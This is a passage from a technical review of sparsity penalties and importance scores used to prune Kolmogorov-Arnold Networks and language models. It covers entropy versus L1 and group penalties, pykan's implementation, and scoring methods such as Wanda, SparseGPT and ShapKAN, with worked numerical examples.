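The slope of the entropy with respect to an edge's size is negative when the edge's share $p_k$ is larger than $e^{-S}$, which is one divided by the effective number of edges. Gradient descent on the entropy alone therefore enlarges every edge above that share and shrinks every edge below it. For edges of size 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.41 and the slopes are −0.39, 0.31 and 1.40. The L1 term adds 1 to each slope, giving 0.61, 1.31 and 2.40, so all three edges shrink, the smallest about four times as fast as the largest.

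As an edge's share $p_k$ approaches zero, $-\log p_k$ grows without limit, so the entropy penalty pulls the edge towards zero more strongly as it shrinks, whereas the pull of an L1 penalty stays constant. Because the entropy slope is divided by $T$, the entropy term also has more influence in a layer whose total is small. If the same three edges were ten times larger, the entropy slopes would be a tenth as steep, and the L1 slopes would still be 1.

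### One entropy per node

Liu and colleagues' own software package, pykan, computes something else. It calculates one entropy for each node's incoming edges (fan-in) and one for each node's outgoing edges (fan-out). Then it averages each kind over the nodes and adds the two averages. In a layer where $a_{ji}$ is the size of the edge from input node $i$ to output node $j$, the shares are

$$p_{ji}=\frac{a_{ji}}{1+\sum_{i'}a_{ji'}},\qquad q_{ji}=\frac{a_{ji}}{1+\sum_{j'}a_{j'i}}$$

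and the penalty with default weights is

$$\sum_{j,i}a_{ji}+2\left[-\frac1{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{j,i}p_{ji}\log_2p_{ji}-\frac1{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{j,i}q_{ji}\log_2q_{ji}\right]$$

The official documentation, *kan package*, lists these defaults as 1 for L1 and 2 for entropy, while the paper sets both to 1. The overall strength $\lambda$ defaults to 0, so training includes no penalty unless the user sets $\lambda$.

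The package also measures an edge's size differently, as the standard deviation of its output over the data divided by 0.1 plus the standard deviation of its input. A constant function has size zero by this measure, even if its average absolute value is large.

Three example layers show what the entropies per node add. Each has three inputs, three outputs and a total size of 3. The calculations in this example omit the 1 in the denominators and use natural logarithms. An input with no edges counts as zero in the average.

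| Layer | Edges | Layer entropy | Mean fan-in entropy | Mean fan-out entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Three of size 1, each joining a different input to a different output | log 3 = 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared input | Three of size 1, all from the same input | log 3 = 1.10 | 0 | (log 3)/3 = 0.37 |
| Uniform | Nine of size 1/3 | log 9 = 2.20 | log 3 = 1.10 | log 3 = 1.10 |

The one-to-one layer and the shared-input layer have the same layer entropy, because both have three equal edges. They also have the same fan-in entropy, because each output depends on a single input in both. Only fan-out entropy differs, and it is lower for the one-to-one layer. A reader might still find the shared-input layer simpler, because it ignores two of the three inputs. Penalising fan-out entropy favours connecting each input to its own output, which is a different aim from using few inputs.

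Fan-in and fan-out entropies also don't compare edges that belong to different nodes. If the edges in the one-to-one layer had sizes 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the layer entropy would fall from 1.10 to 0.29, although the layer would still have three edges. The fan-in and fan-out entropies would remain zero. Penalizing layer entropy therefore rewards making one necessary function much larger than the others, while penalizing fan-in and fan-out entropies does not.

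The arrangement of edges matters in larger matrices too. *A Novel Sparse Regularizer* (Bayandorian, 2023) compares two 256 × 256 weight matrices that each contain 1,024 ones, scattered at random in one and confined to a central 64 × 64 block in the other. Both matrices have the same L1 and L2 penalties and the same layer entropy, log 1,024. But the mean fan-in entropy is about 1.25 for the scattered matrix and 0.69 for the block, where three quarters of the rows are empty. The paper proposes penalizing differences between neighbouring weights in the matrix. That penalty depends on the order of the nodes, which is arbitrary in a fully connected layer, whereas fan-in and fan-out entropies stay the same when the nodes are reordered.

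### The effect of adding 1

The 1 added to pykan's denominators prevents division by zero when a node has no edges left. It also makes the entropy depend on the scale of the layer. A lone edge of size $s$ has a share of $s/(s+1)$ instead of 1, so it still adds to the penalty. It contributes 0.5 bits to its node's entropy at size 1 and peaks at 0.53 bits at size 0.58. The contribution approaches zero for very small and very large edges.

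Real edges are often in the range where this matters. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the edge carrying $\sin(\pi x)$ has a size of about 1.04 by pykan's measure, and the edge carrying $y^2$ has a size of about 0.44. The next table gives the sum of the two average entropies, in bits, for the same three layers at different total sizes:

| Total size | One-to-one | Shared input | Uniform |
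|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 3.00 |

The uniform layer always has the highest entropy. The one-to-one and shared-input layers have the same penalty when each edge has size 1, and the shared-input layer has the lower penalty when the edges are smaller. The software therefore matches the plain formula's ranking of these two layers only when the edges are larger than 1.

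The balance between the two terms also changes with width, because pykan sums the L1 term over edges but averages the entropies over nodes. In a one-to-one layer with edges of size 1, the entropy part equals 2 at any width, while the L1 part grows from 3 with three nodes to 100 with a hundred. Widening a network without changing the weights on the two terms therefore makes the penalty mostly L1.

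### A direct comparison with a group penalty

Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested a fan-out entropy against a group penalty. Their method looks for hidden factors behind scientific time series and links each factor to named measurements. It first trains an encoder that turns the measurements into factors $z_j$. Then it freezes the encoder and trains a decoder that adds up one small network per factor:

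$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\sum_jf_j(z_j)+\mathbf b$$

The influence of factor $j$ on measurement $i$ is the absolute change in $f_j$'s output for that measurement when $z_j$ goes from −1 to +1. A symmetric effect such as $z_j^2$ would score zero, so Fan and colleagues suggest other measures for these. The influences form a matrix with one column per factor. The penalty is the average entropy of the columns, so it is lower when each factor affects few measurements.

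Fan and colleagues argue for entropy by comparing two columns with the same total influence $\alpha$ over $D$ measurements. One column puts everything on a single measurement and the other spreads it evenly:

| Penalty | Concentrated column | Diffuse column |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Group (length of the column) | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/\sqrt D$ |
| Entropy | 0 | $\log D$ |

With $D=30$, the group penalty is about 5.5 times smaller on the diffuse column than on the other column. Fan and colleagues add that the two columns are equivalent for reconstructing the data, but that is too strong, because a factor that drives one measurement can't reconstruct it properly if its influence is spread over thirty. The table does show which column each penalty favors when the data allow either.

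For the experiment they generated data with 30 measurements and six true factors. Each factor drove its own block of measurements, and three measurements were pure noise. The model had room for 12 factors. They ran entropy at one strength and the group penalty at four, with five random seeds each. The support score measures how well a column's three largest entries match the measurements that the factor really drives, and the last column gives the share of influence on those three entries:

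| Penalty | Strength | Support score | Share in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 50 | 0.978 ± 0.044 | 0.685 |
| Group | 10 | 0.822 ± 0.113 | 0.632 |
| Group | 50 | 0.867 ± 0.130 | 0.643 |
| Group | 100 | 0.911 ± 0.083 | 0.642 |
| Group | 1,000 | 0.556 ± 0.199 | 0.683 |

The entropy penalty did best, but its lead of 0.067 over the best group setting is smaller than the spread between that setting's runs. At strength 1,000, the group penalty concentrated the columns as much as entropy did, but on the wrong measurements. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the penalty shrinking the columns until noise determined which entries were largest.

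The group penalty covers a factor's whole column. An L1 penalty on single entries would compete more closely with the entropy penalty at removing individual edges, but the comparison doesn't include one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that entropy works better than this group penalty than that it works better than magnitude penalties in general.

In a separate test without any sparsity penalty, the support score was 0.378. Some of the drop may reflect less concentrated columns, because the score used a concentration cutoff of 0.50 and the average share in the top three was only 0.472. Another test removed the part of the encoder's training that uses changes over time. The columns became more concentrated than in the full method, with 0.771 of the influence in the top three, but the support score was only 0.400, so concentrated edges can be easy to read and still be wrong.

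Entropy alone can't remove a factor, because scaling down its whole column leaves the shares unchanged. Fan and colleagues therefore exclude a column from the penalty once its total falls below 1% of the largest column's total. Pykan's added 1 has a similar effect, since a node's entropy approaches zero as its edges do.

The support score fell to 0.733 with room for 16 or 20 factors instead of 12. Some of the surplus factors kept nearly uniform columns that were too large for the 1% rule to exclude, and the entropy term was too weak to concentrate them. Fan and colleagues advise skipping such factors when interpreting the results.

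### Edges that fall behind early

The entropy penalty isn't convex. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint between two settings than the average of its values at those settings. Two edges of sizes (1, 0) have zero entropy, and so do two edges of sizes (0, 1), but halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 0.69. Training can therefore reach different solutions depending on which edge starts out larger. Fan and colleagues note that, because entropy isn't convex, the standard proofs that a group penalty finds the right edges don't apply to it, and that no equivalent guarantee exists for entropy.

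If the two edges are duplicates, it makes no difference which one survives. But the penalty can also eliminate an edge that the network needs. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has one weight for each input. With an entropy penalty of strength 0.5 and no L1 term, the total loss is

$$\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2+0.5\,S$$

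The total loss is 0.35 with both weights at 1 and 0.5 with one dropped, so keeping both edges is better even with the penalty. But if $w_1$ is already at 1 and $w_2$ is below about 0.11, the entropy term outweighs the gain in accuracy, and gradient descent takes $w_2$ to zero. An L1 penalty of the same strength would let $w_2$ grow to 0.5.

Lost edges are also hard to recover. In the exact formula, the entropy's slope is infinite at a share of zero, so no finite gain in accuracy can restore an edge by small steps. Pykan adds 0.0001 inside the logarithm, which caps the slope for a node's own entropy at about 13 bits per unit of share.

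Liu and colleagues found that an unlucky random seed could leave the pruned network larger than necessary. They didn't trace this to the entropy term, and a non-convex prediction loss could produce the same effect. Fan and colleagues describe a related danger in their own method. Without the 1% rule, they argue, the penalty would force each surplus factor onto some measurement, probably whichever one the optimiser happened to favour first. A reader would then see a clear link that didn't reflect a real relationship.

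One precaution is to apply the penalty late. MOSAIC adds its entropy term only after freezing the encoder, so the term can't change the factors, although it can still lock in the wrong links between factors and measurements. In a KAN trained with the penalty from the start, early differences between edges may be little more than random initial values.

### Functions that need many inputs

Some outputs really do depend on many inputs equally. Suppose the output is the sum of $n$ independent inputs, each with variance 1, divided by $\sqrt n$ so that the output also has variance 1. The correct one-layer network has $n$ equal edges, which is the arrangement with the highest possible entropy. Keeping them all adds $\lambda\log n$ to the loss. Keeping only one edge removes the entropy but raises the prediction loss, here half the average squared error, to $\tfrac12(1-1/n)$. The network with one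 edge has the lower total once

$$\lambda>\frac{1-1/n}{2\log n}$$

The threshold is 0.36 for two inputs, 0.20 for ten and 0.11 for a hundred. With a hundred inputs, a penalty just above the threshold favours a network that explains 1% of the variation over one that explains all of it.

Such extreme distortion is unlikely at the strengths people usually choose. When Liu and colleagues pruned KANs on mathematical functions and physics formulas, they set $\lambda$ to 0.01 or 0.001. Milder distortion is harder to notice, because the network may keep the inputs but combine them in an unfamiliar way. For the formula $(a+b)/(1+ab)$, which gives the sum of two velocities in special relativity, Liu and colleagues constructed a KAN with four hidden layers of two nodes each, but the pruned KAN needed only one such layer. They warn that a smaller graph can be harder to interpret, because it packs information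 into less space than people are used to.

A factor can still reach many measurements despite a fan-out penalty. Fan and colleagues applied MOSAIC to simulations of a small RNA molecule that folds into a hairpin, using 28 measurements of distances between its parts, eight of which describe the loop at the tip. The method selected the factor that differed most between the molecule's intact and disrupted states. On average, 88% of that factor's eight largest influences were on the loop measurements, at least 13 percentage points more than for any other method they tried. These influences were mostly on the loop in four of five runs and on the stem in the fifth.

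### Motor models and analogue circuits

Two groups have recently used the KAN entropy penalty outside the original software examples. *PH-KAN* (El Messaoudi, Cherifi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on simulated data from an electric motor, with separate KANs for the stored energy, the exchange of energy between parts of the motor, the energy losses and the effect of the control inputs. The training loss combines L1, the layer entropy and a penalty on the spline coefficients. The paper gives the layer-entropy formula but names pykan as its implementation, so it isn't clear which version of the entropy shaped the graphs.

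After pruning, the energy network had one main branch for each of the three state variables. Each branch was roughly quadratic, consistent with the true energy, which is a sum of three squares. The network for energy exchange correctly depended on the two magnetic fluxes and not on the momentum, but its functions did not match the true formula exactly. The network for losses varied with the state of the motor, although the true losses have constant coefficients. El Messaoudi and colleagues point out that the four networks can compensate for one another's errors when they train together. They compare the pruned graphs with the known equations but not with graphs trained without entropy, so the contribution of the entropy term remains unknown.

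*Physical neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (Vidamour, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of analogue electronic filters for each edge, so removing an edge saves circuitry. Its penalty is the sum of an L1 term and a layer entropy, with a single strength $\lambda$ for both. It calculates each edge's share of the total separately for each input and then averages the shares, whereas the KAN paper averages the sizes first. The two methods can give different entropies. Suppose one edge outputs 1 and then 0 on two inputs, while another outputs 0 and then 9. Averaging the sizes first gives shares of 0.1 and 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33. Averaging the shares gives 0.5 each and an entropy of 0.69, because each edge is the only active one on one of the inputs.

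Vidamour and colleagues illustrate the penalty by training a network with hidden layers of three and two nodes to compute $\cos(a)+b\cos^2(a)$. Pruning removed two of the three nodes in the first hidden layer and left the second intact. In larger tests on robot arms and other control tasks, their networks often needed fewer parameters than ordinary MLPs. But they counted parameters before pruning, so those savings come from putting functions on the edges, not from removing edges with the penalty's help.

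## How is the importance of a connection measured before it is cut?

Training with a penalty leaves many edges small but few exactly zero, so someone still has to decide which ones to cut. The direct way to measure an edge's importance is to remove it, rerun the network on a set of examples and record how much the output or the loss changes. Doing this for every edge takes 15 reruns for a 2-5-1 network and billions for a language model. An importance score estimates the same change with less computation. The simplest scores use only the edge's own weight, while others account for its effect on the final output.

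### Weight magnitude and input size

Magnitude pruning scores an edge by the absolute value of its weight, $|w_{ij}|$, and needs no data. It can misrank edges when their inputs differ in scale. Suppose a node computes $0.1x_1+1x_2$, where $x_1$ is usually around 100 and $x_2$ around 1. The first edge contributes about 10 and the second about 1, but magnitude pruning cuts the first because its weight is smaller.

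This happens in large language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work showing that, from about 6 billion parameters upward, a few hidden features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Their method, Wanda, multiplies each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

Here $X_j$ is the vector of input $j$'s values over all the tokens in a small set of sample texts, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is its Euclidean length. Cutting the edge changes node $i$'s sum by $w_{ij}x_j$ on each token. The square root of the sum of the squares of these changes equals $S_{ij}$, so Wanda measures how much a cut affects the next node.

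Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of several LLaMA models, with no retraining, and averaged accuracy over seven tasks. SparseGPT is a more expensive method that also adjusts the remaining weights:

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 66.3% |

Wanda can overrate an edge whose input barely varies. If an input is always 10 and its weight is 0.1, the edge adds a constant 1 to the node, and the user could move that constant into the bias and delete the edge without changing the node's output. Wanda would rank this edge above one with weight 0.5 whose input varies between −1 and 1. Using the spread of the input instead of its length would avoid this.

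Wanda also doesn't account for anything after the next node. This matters less because Wanda only compares edges that enter the same node, and those edges share the same route to the output. But this comparison can leave useless nodes in the graph, which makes it harder to read. At 50% sparsity, every node keeps half its incoming edges, however useless the node is, and it drops out only if every node it feeds cuts the edge from it. Sun and colleagues found that comparing edges within each node worked better than comparing them within each layer for language models, but they saw no such advantage for image classifiers.

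### Estimates of the change in loss

A gradient includes the rest of the network. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight $w$, and $H$ is the second derivative, then setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx-gw+\tfrac12Hw^2$$

First-order scores use $|gw|$. *Wanda++* (2025) cites evidence that adding gradient information improves Wanda's ranking. But when training has converged without a penalty, the average slope $g$ is close to zero for every weight, including the essential ones. For example, a single weight with prediction loss $\tfrac12(w-0.8)^2$ has its minimum at $w=0.8$, where $g=0$, so its first-order score is 0. Deleting the weight would raise the loss by 0.32, which the second-order term gives exactly.

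When training uses an L1 penalty, the slope of the prediction loss at the minimum of the penalised loss has size $\lambda$ for every surviving weight, because it has to offset the slope of the penalty. The first-order score is then $\lambda|w|$, which ranks the edges exactly as magnitude does, so computing gradients over the training set does not change the ranking.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, uses the second-order term for each weight separately. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also accounts for how pairs of weights interact. SparseGPT applies the same idea to the inputs of one layer at a time:

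$$S_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^\top X+\delta I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. With $\delta=0$, this is the increase in the squared error of the node's sum after the other weights have adjusted to compensate for the cut. Sun and colleagues show that if we also ignore the interactions between inputs, the formula becomes the square of Wanda's score. Computing Wanda's score can be 300 times faster, because it needs no matrix inverse.

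These derivatives describe small changes, but deleting a weight may be a large one. Suppose a network outputs $\tanh(wx)$ with $w=10$ and $x=1$, and the target is 1. The curve is so flat there that the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to $w$ are both nearly zero, yet deleting the weight drops the output from about 1 to 0. Pruning by magnitude would have kept this weight because it is large.

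### From the first KAN rule to a backward score

The first version of pykan pruned whole nodes. It took the edge sizes $|\phi|_1$ from the L1 penalty and gave node $i$ two numbers, one for its largest incoming edge and one for its largest outgoing edge:

$$I_i=\max_k|\phi_{k\to i}|_1,\qquad O_i=\max_j|\phi_{i\to j}|_1$$

A node stays only if its incoming and outgoing scores both exceed a threshold, which *kan package* sets at 0.01 by default. This rule removes nodes with negligible input or output, but it doesn't account for what happens two layers later. The result also depends on the units of the data. If the output is a length of about 5 metres and the user records it in kilometres, the scores of the final edges shrink to about 0.005 and the rule removes every hidden node.

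*KAN 2.0* (2024) replaced this with a score that starts at the output and works backward. Let $E_{ij}$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the values on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, and $N_j$ the spread of node $j$ itself. Each output node gets a score of 1. Then, layer by layer,

$$B_{ij}=A_j\,\frac{E_{ij}}{N_j},\qquad A_i=\sum_jB_{ij}$$

An edge's score $B$ is the score of the node it enters, multiplied by the ratio of the edge's spread to that node's spread. A node's score $A$ is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores. If we multiply a hidden node's values by ten and adjust the next function to compensate, the network's output and all of these scores stay the same.

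Here is a network with two separate branches, $x_1\to h_1\to y$ and $x_2\to h_2\to y$, and independent inputs:

| Edge | Spread $E$ | Receiving node's spread $N$ | Receiving node's score $A$ | Edge score $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1\to y$ | 1 | 1.0002 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $h_2\to y$ | 0.02 | 1.0002 | 1 | 0.02 |
| $x_1\to h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x_2\to h_2$ | 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The edge $x_2\to h_2$ ranks first by spread alone, but its backward score is only 0.02 because almost nothing that reaches $h_2$ goes any further. The current default pruning thresholds are 0.01 for nodes and 0.03 for edges, according to MetaBox's *src.environment.problem.SOO.COCO_BBOB.kan.MultKAN*, which documents a bundled copy of pykan. Node pruning therefore keeps $h_2$, and edge pruning then cuts both of its edges.

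*KAN 2.0* compares the two scores in drawings of trained networks. For $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, where all four inputs matter equally, the older score made $x_3$ and $x_4$ look more important than $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the backward score gave all four the same importance. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$, many first-layer edges were active but led to inactive edges, and only the drawing based on the backward score faded them out. These are single examples on functions with known answers.

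### What the thresholds mean

For independent edges that lead directly into the output, $B^2$ is the edge's share of the output's variance. A threshold of 0.03 therefore removes edges that each account for less than 0.09% of that variance. One such edge contributes little, but a hundred edges with scores of 0.029 would together account for about 8%.

*KAN 2.0* gives a hypothetical example in which pruning keeps the first five of the 100 inputs to the function $\sum_{i=0}^{99}x_i^2/2^i$. If a single-layer KAN learned this function exactly, the first input would score 0.87 and each later input would score half as much as the one before it. The default input threshold of 0.01 would keep seven inputs, and the other 93 would account for 0.006% of the variance.

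Pykan computes an edge's score for each output separately and then averages the scores, so in a network with many outputs it can prune an edge that one output needs. Suppose a network has 40 outputs and one of them depends on a single edge. That edge scores 1 for its own output and 0 for the other 39. The average is 0.025, which is below the default threshold, so pykan prunes the edge and the output stops responding to the input.

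The backward score can also mislead within a single path, because it measures how much a value varies and not whether the next function responds to that variation. Suppose one edge into a hidden node always outputs either 0 or $2\pi$, the output of another has a spread of 0.5, and the next function is a sine. Adding $2\pi$ never changes a sine, so the first edge has no effect, yet it scores 0.99. The second edge causes all the variation in the sine's output but scores only 0.16.

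*Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging* scores the edges and then traces every path from input to output. The backward recursion sums the products of $E/N$ along all these paths in one pass, but listing the paths separately shows which route an input takes through the network.

### Scores that change with the data

Spreads and averages depend on the examples run through the network. In *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind MOSAIC) argue that pykan can therefore rank the same nodes differently when the inputs come from a different range. Their alternative, ShapKAN, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

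The $n$ nodes of one layer are the team. For any subset $S$ of them, $v(S)$ is the network's average output when only those nodes pass their values on. A node's score is the average change in $v$ when it joins, over all the orders in which the nodes could join:

$$\text{Shap}(i)=\frac1{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_\pi+i\big)-v\big(P_\pi\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$. $P_\pi$ is the set of nodes that join before node $i$ in that order, and $P_\pi+i$ is the same set with node $i$ added.

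A layer of five nodes has 32 subsets, so ShapKAN computes each node's Shapley value exactly. For layers of eight or more nodes, it samples random orders of the nodes and can pair each order with its reverse to reduce the sampling error. It prunes from the first hidden layer upward and recomputes the scores at each layer.

Fan and colleagues trained KANs with five hidden nodes on four functions, with inputs between −1 and 1, and scored the nodes' importance on the full range and on each half. The top node changed between ranges for three of the four functions with the standard score, while the top two nodes stayed the same for all four with ShapKAN. ShapKAN's scores still changed between ranges, with one node's share falling from 62% to 45%.

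The comparison exaggerates how much the standard scores fluctuate, though, because their total also changes. For one function, the standard scores add up to 1.00 on the full range but to 1.60 and 1.61 on the halves, while ShapKAN's add up to 1 in all three cases. Fan and colleagues point to a node whose standard score rose from 13% to 32%, but when the scores are rescaled to the same total, it rose from 13% to 20%.

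They then removed the same number of nodes with each method and retrained. The table gives the test error and its standard deviation:

| Function | Standard score | ShapKAN |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
| $\exp(J_0(20x_1)+x_2^2)$ | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
| $\tanh(5(x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4-1))$ | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
| $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$ | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

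($J_0$ is a Bessel function, an oscillating curve.) Only the first difference is clearly larger than the spread between runs. On the last function, both methods kept one hidden node, which is enough to represent the function exactly, but both had an error above 0.6. That network was trained without a sparsity penalty, so the computation was probably spread over several nodes and no single node could preserve it.

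The definition of $v$ also has a weakness, because it averages the output rather than the size of the change. Suppose $y=x_1+0.1x_2^2$, with one hidden node for each term and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The node for $x_1$ accounts for 99.7% of the output's variance, but its average is zero. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, and ShapKAN would prune it first.

An edge's importance score may reasonably depend on the data used to compute it. For example, an edge that computes $\max(0,x)$ outputs zero whenever $x$ is negative, so its score should be zero if it is measured only on negative inputs. If the edge is pruned because of that score, it would be a mistake to use the pruned network on positive inputs, where the edge matters.

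### When a KAN component costs nothing to delete

The function on each KAN edge is a sum, $\phi(z)=\sum_i\theta_ib_i(z)$, where each $b_i$ is a fixed bump that is nonzero only over a short stretch of the grid and $\theta_i$ is its learned coefficient. In *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons*, Tavory and Feder (2026) used Fisher information to study when one of these terms is redundant. Fisher information measures how much a model's predicted probabilities respond to a tiny change in a parameter.

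Two things have to happen for a piece to register. Some data must land on its stretch of the grid, and a change in the edge's value must reach the output. Tavory and Feder combine them into the "effective exposure":

$$\rho_i=\mathbb E\big[R\cdot\mathbf 1\{b_i(z)\neq0\}\big]$$

$R$ is the squared slope of the network's output with respect to the edge's value, multiplied by a factor that is constant if the noise is constant. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals one when the piece is active and zero otherwise.

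If no data reach the piece, deleting it leaves every prediction on those data unchanged, whatever its coefficient. The exposure is also zero if data reach the piece but the rest of the network is flat there, and in that case deletion can change the predictions. Suppose the next function is $\max(0,h)$, and $h$ lies between −2 and −1 only because one piece contributes −3. The output stays at 0 if that piece changes slightly, but deleting the piece moves $h$, and so the output, to between 1 and 2. Tavory and Feder therefore recommend direct deletion only for pieces that no data reach, with the exposures recomputed after each cut.

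They also tested whether the size of a piece's coefficient is a good guide to its importance. In simulations of an edge with 16 pieces, run with 24 random seeds, exposure had a correlation of 0.75 with a piece's Fisher information after controlling for the coefficient. The coefficient had a correlation of 0.01 with Fisher information after controlling for exposure. The 0.75 correlation is partly due to how exposure is defined, since it is an upper bound on the Fisher information.

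Coefficients still matter for pruning. In a one-layer KAN with Gaussian noise, deleting a piece without refitting changes the predictions by $\tfrac12\theta_i^2$ times the piece's Fisher information, where $\theta_i$ is its coefficient. This has the same form as Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a piece whose coefficient is exactly zero therefore doesn't change the predictions. But the experiment shows that a piece with a small coefficient can have high Fisher information, so neither number is enough alone. Tavory and Feder don't claim that their criterion improves pruning in practice.

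### Making the cut

Once the edges are scored, the user must still choose where to cut. One option is to rank all edges together and remove those below a single global threshold. Suppose one layer has four edges with weights near 1 and the next has four with weights near 0.1. Removing the four smallest deletes the whole second layer and disconnects the network. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2026) reports that magnitude pruning often causes this "layer collapse" in larger models, though it works very well on small or heavily regularised ones. Cutting the same fraction from each layer prevents the collapse, but removes useful edges from layers where nearly every edge matters.

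The user can also fix the number of nodes or connections to keep instead of setting a threshold. ShapKAN offers both options, as well as a cutoff relative to the layer's total. The pykan tutorial *API 7* shows automatic pruning by threshold and a manual mode in which the user lists the nodes to keep. A fixed number guarantees a graph of readable size, but the network may perform worse at that size.

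Scores go out of date once any connection or node is cut. Wanda prunes one layer at a time and recomputes the inputs to the next layer from the pruned network. Pykan removes nodes, reruns the data, recomputes the scores and then removes edges. The most cautious schedule repeatedly cuts a few edges, retrains and rescores, which requires many training runs.

Cutting edges can strand nodes, as it did with $h_2$. To find the active graph, a program keeps only the nodes it can reach both going forward from the inputs and going backward from the outputs.

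Retraining the surviving weights usually recovers some accuracy, but it also changes the edges that a reader wanted to inspect. Wanda leaves the surviving weights as they were in the dense model, while SparseGPT changes them.

### Edges that back each other up

Suppose two hidden nodes always hold the same value, either 0 or 1, and the output is $\min(1,h_1+h_2)$. Cutting either node's edge to the output changes nothing, because the other edge is enough to bring the output to 1. Both edges therefore have an ablation score of zero, and their gradients are also zero. Pruning all edges that score below a threshold removes both, which makes the output 0 for every input. If the user instead cuts one edge and scores again, the other has a nonzero ablation score because the output now depends on it.

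Scores that divide credit have the opposite problem. The backward KAN score gives each of the two edges 0.5, and the Shapley value also splits the credit equally, so a threshold keeps both edges and the reader sees two when one would be enough.

Even a score that accounts for interactions can fail when the user cuts all the chosen edges at once. Let a node compute $0.5x+0.5x'+0.3z$, where $x'$ is a copy of $x$, $z$ is independent and all three have variance 1. SparseGPT's formula gives the two copies scores near zero, since a larger weight on one can make up for removing the other, and gives $z$ a score of 0.09 per example. Cutting the two lowest-scoring edges together removes both copies and leaves 8% of the node's variance. If the user instead cuts one copy and raises the other's weight to 1 before cutting again, the second cut removes $z$ and leaves 92% of the variance.

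The curvature score of Tan and colleagues tries to measure directly whether an edge has substitutes. It compares the length $d$ of an edge with the average distance $W$ that something would have to travel from the neighbours of the sending node to the neighbours of the receiving node:

$$\kappa=1-\frac Wd$$

Where many short detours exist, $W$ is small and $\kappa$ is positive. An edge that bridges two clusters has a negative $\kappa$, and the method treats it as critical. On small and medium-sized image classifiers, the method found more removable edges than magnitude, gradient or SparseGPT scores did. Calculating $\kappa$ takes a lot of computation, so Tan and colleagues suggest removing the smallest weights by magnitude first.

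Edges can also cancel each other out. If two edges into a node carry the same signal with opposite signs and spreads of 5 and 4.9, cutting either one alone does a lot of damage, while cutting both removes a net spread of only 0.1. Testing every pair would catch this, but the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small form about 512 million pairs, and larger groups can cancel too. Learning a mask by optimisation avoids testing each group separately by adjusting all the on-off choices together.

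## Do penalties and pruning recover a structure that is already known?

The most direct way to test a penalty or an importance score is to generate data from a known formula, train and prune a network on those data, and compare the remaining graph with the formula. Liu and colleagues did this with $f(x,y)=\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. Three edges are enough to represent this formula, so any others that remain after pruning are unnecessary.

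### One run from start to finish

Training with the L1 and entropy penalties and then pruning reduces the 2-5-1 network to three edges, whose curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

The user then replaces each curve with a formula. A learned curve is usually a shifted and stretched version of a textbook function $f$, so the software fits

$$c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

to points sampled from the curve. It searches a grid of values for $a$ and $b$, and finds $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. A user who doesn't recognise a curve can ask for a list of candidates from a library.

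After this step the network has 12 parameters, four per edge. Further training adjusts them until the error reaches the limit of the computer's precision, and the software prints $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$. Reaching that limit is a much stricter test than low error after pruning, because if the user had chosen a parabola where the true function is a sine, no values of the 12 parameters would bring the error to zero.

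Kucherenko and Shah also recovered the exact formula in their rerun. The ordinary network they selected for comparison had 15,501 parameters and a test error of 0.0044.

Both runs started with the right number of layers. When Liu and colleagues gave the network more layers than it needed, some of the extra edges harmlessly passed their input on unchanged. But with the default type of edge, the graph could stay complicated even under a sparsity penalty. On a four-input function that needs three layers of edges, a KAN with only two learned wildly oscillating curves that don't resemble any part of the formula.

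### How the result depends on penalty strength

Liu and colleagues repeated the training on the same function with three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Active hidden nodes | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Several are very similar to one another |
| 0.001 | 2 | Nearly the same values with opposite signs |
| 0.1 | 1 | The correct sum |

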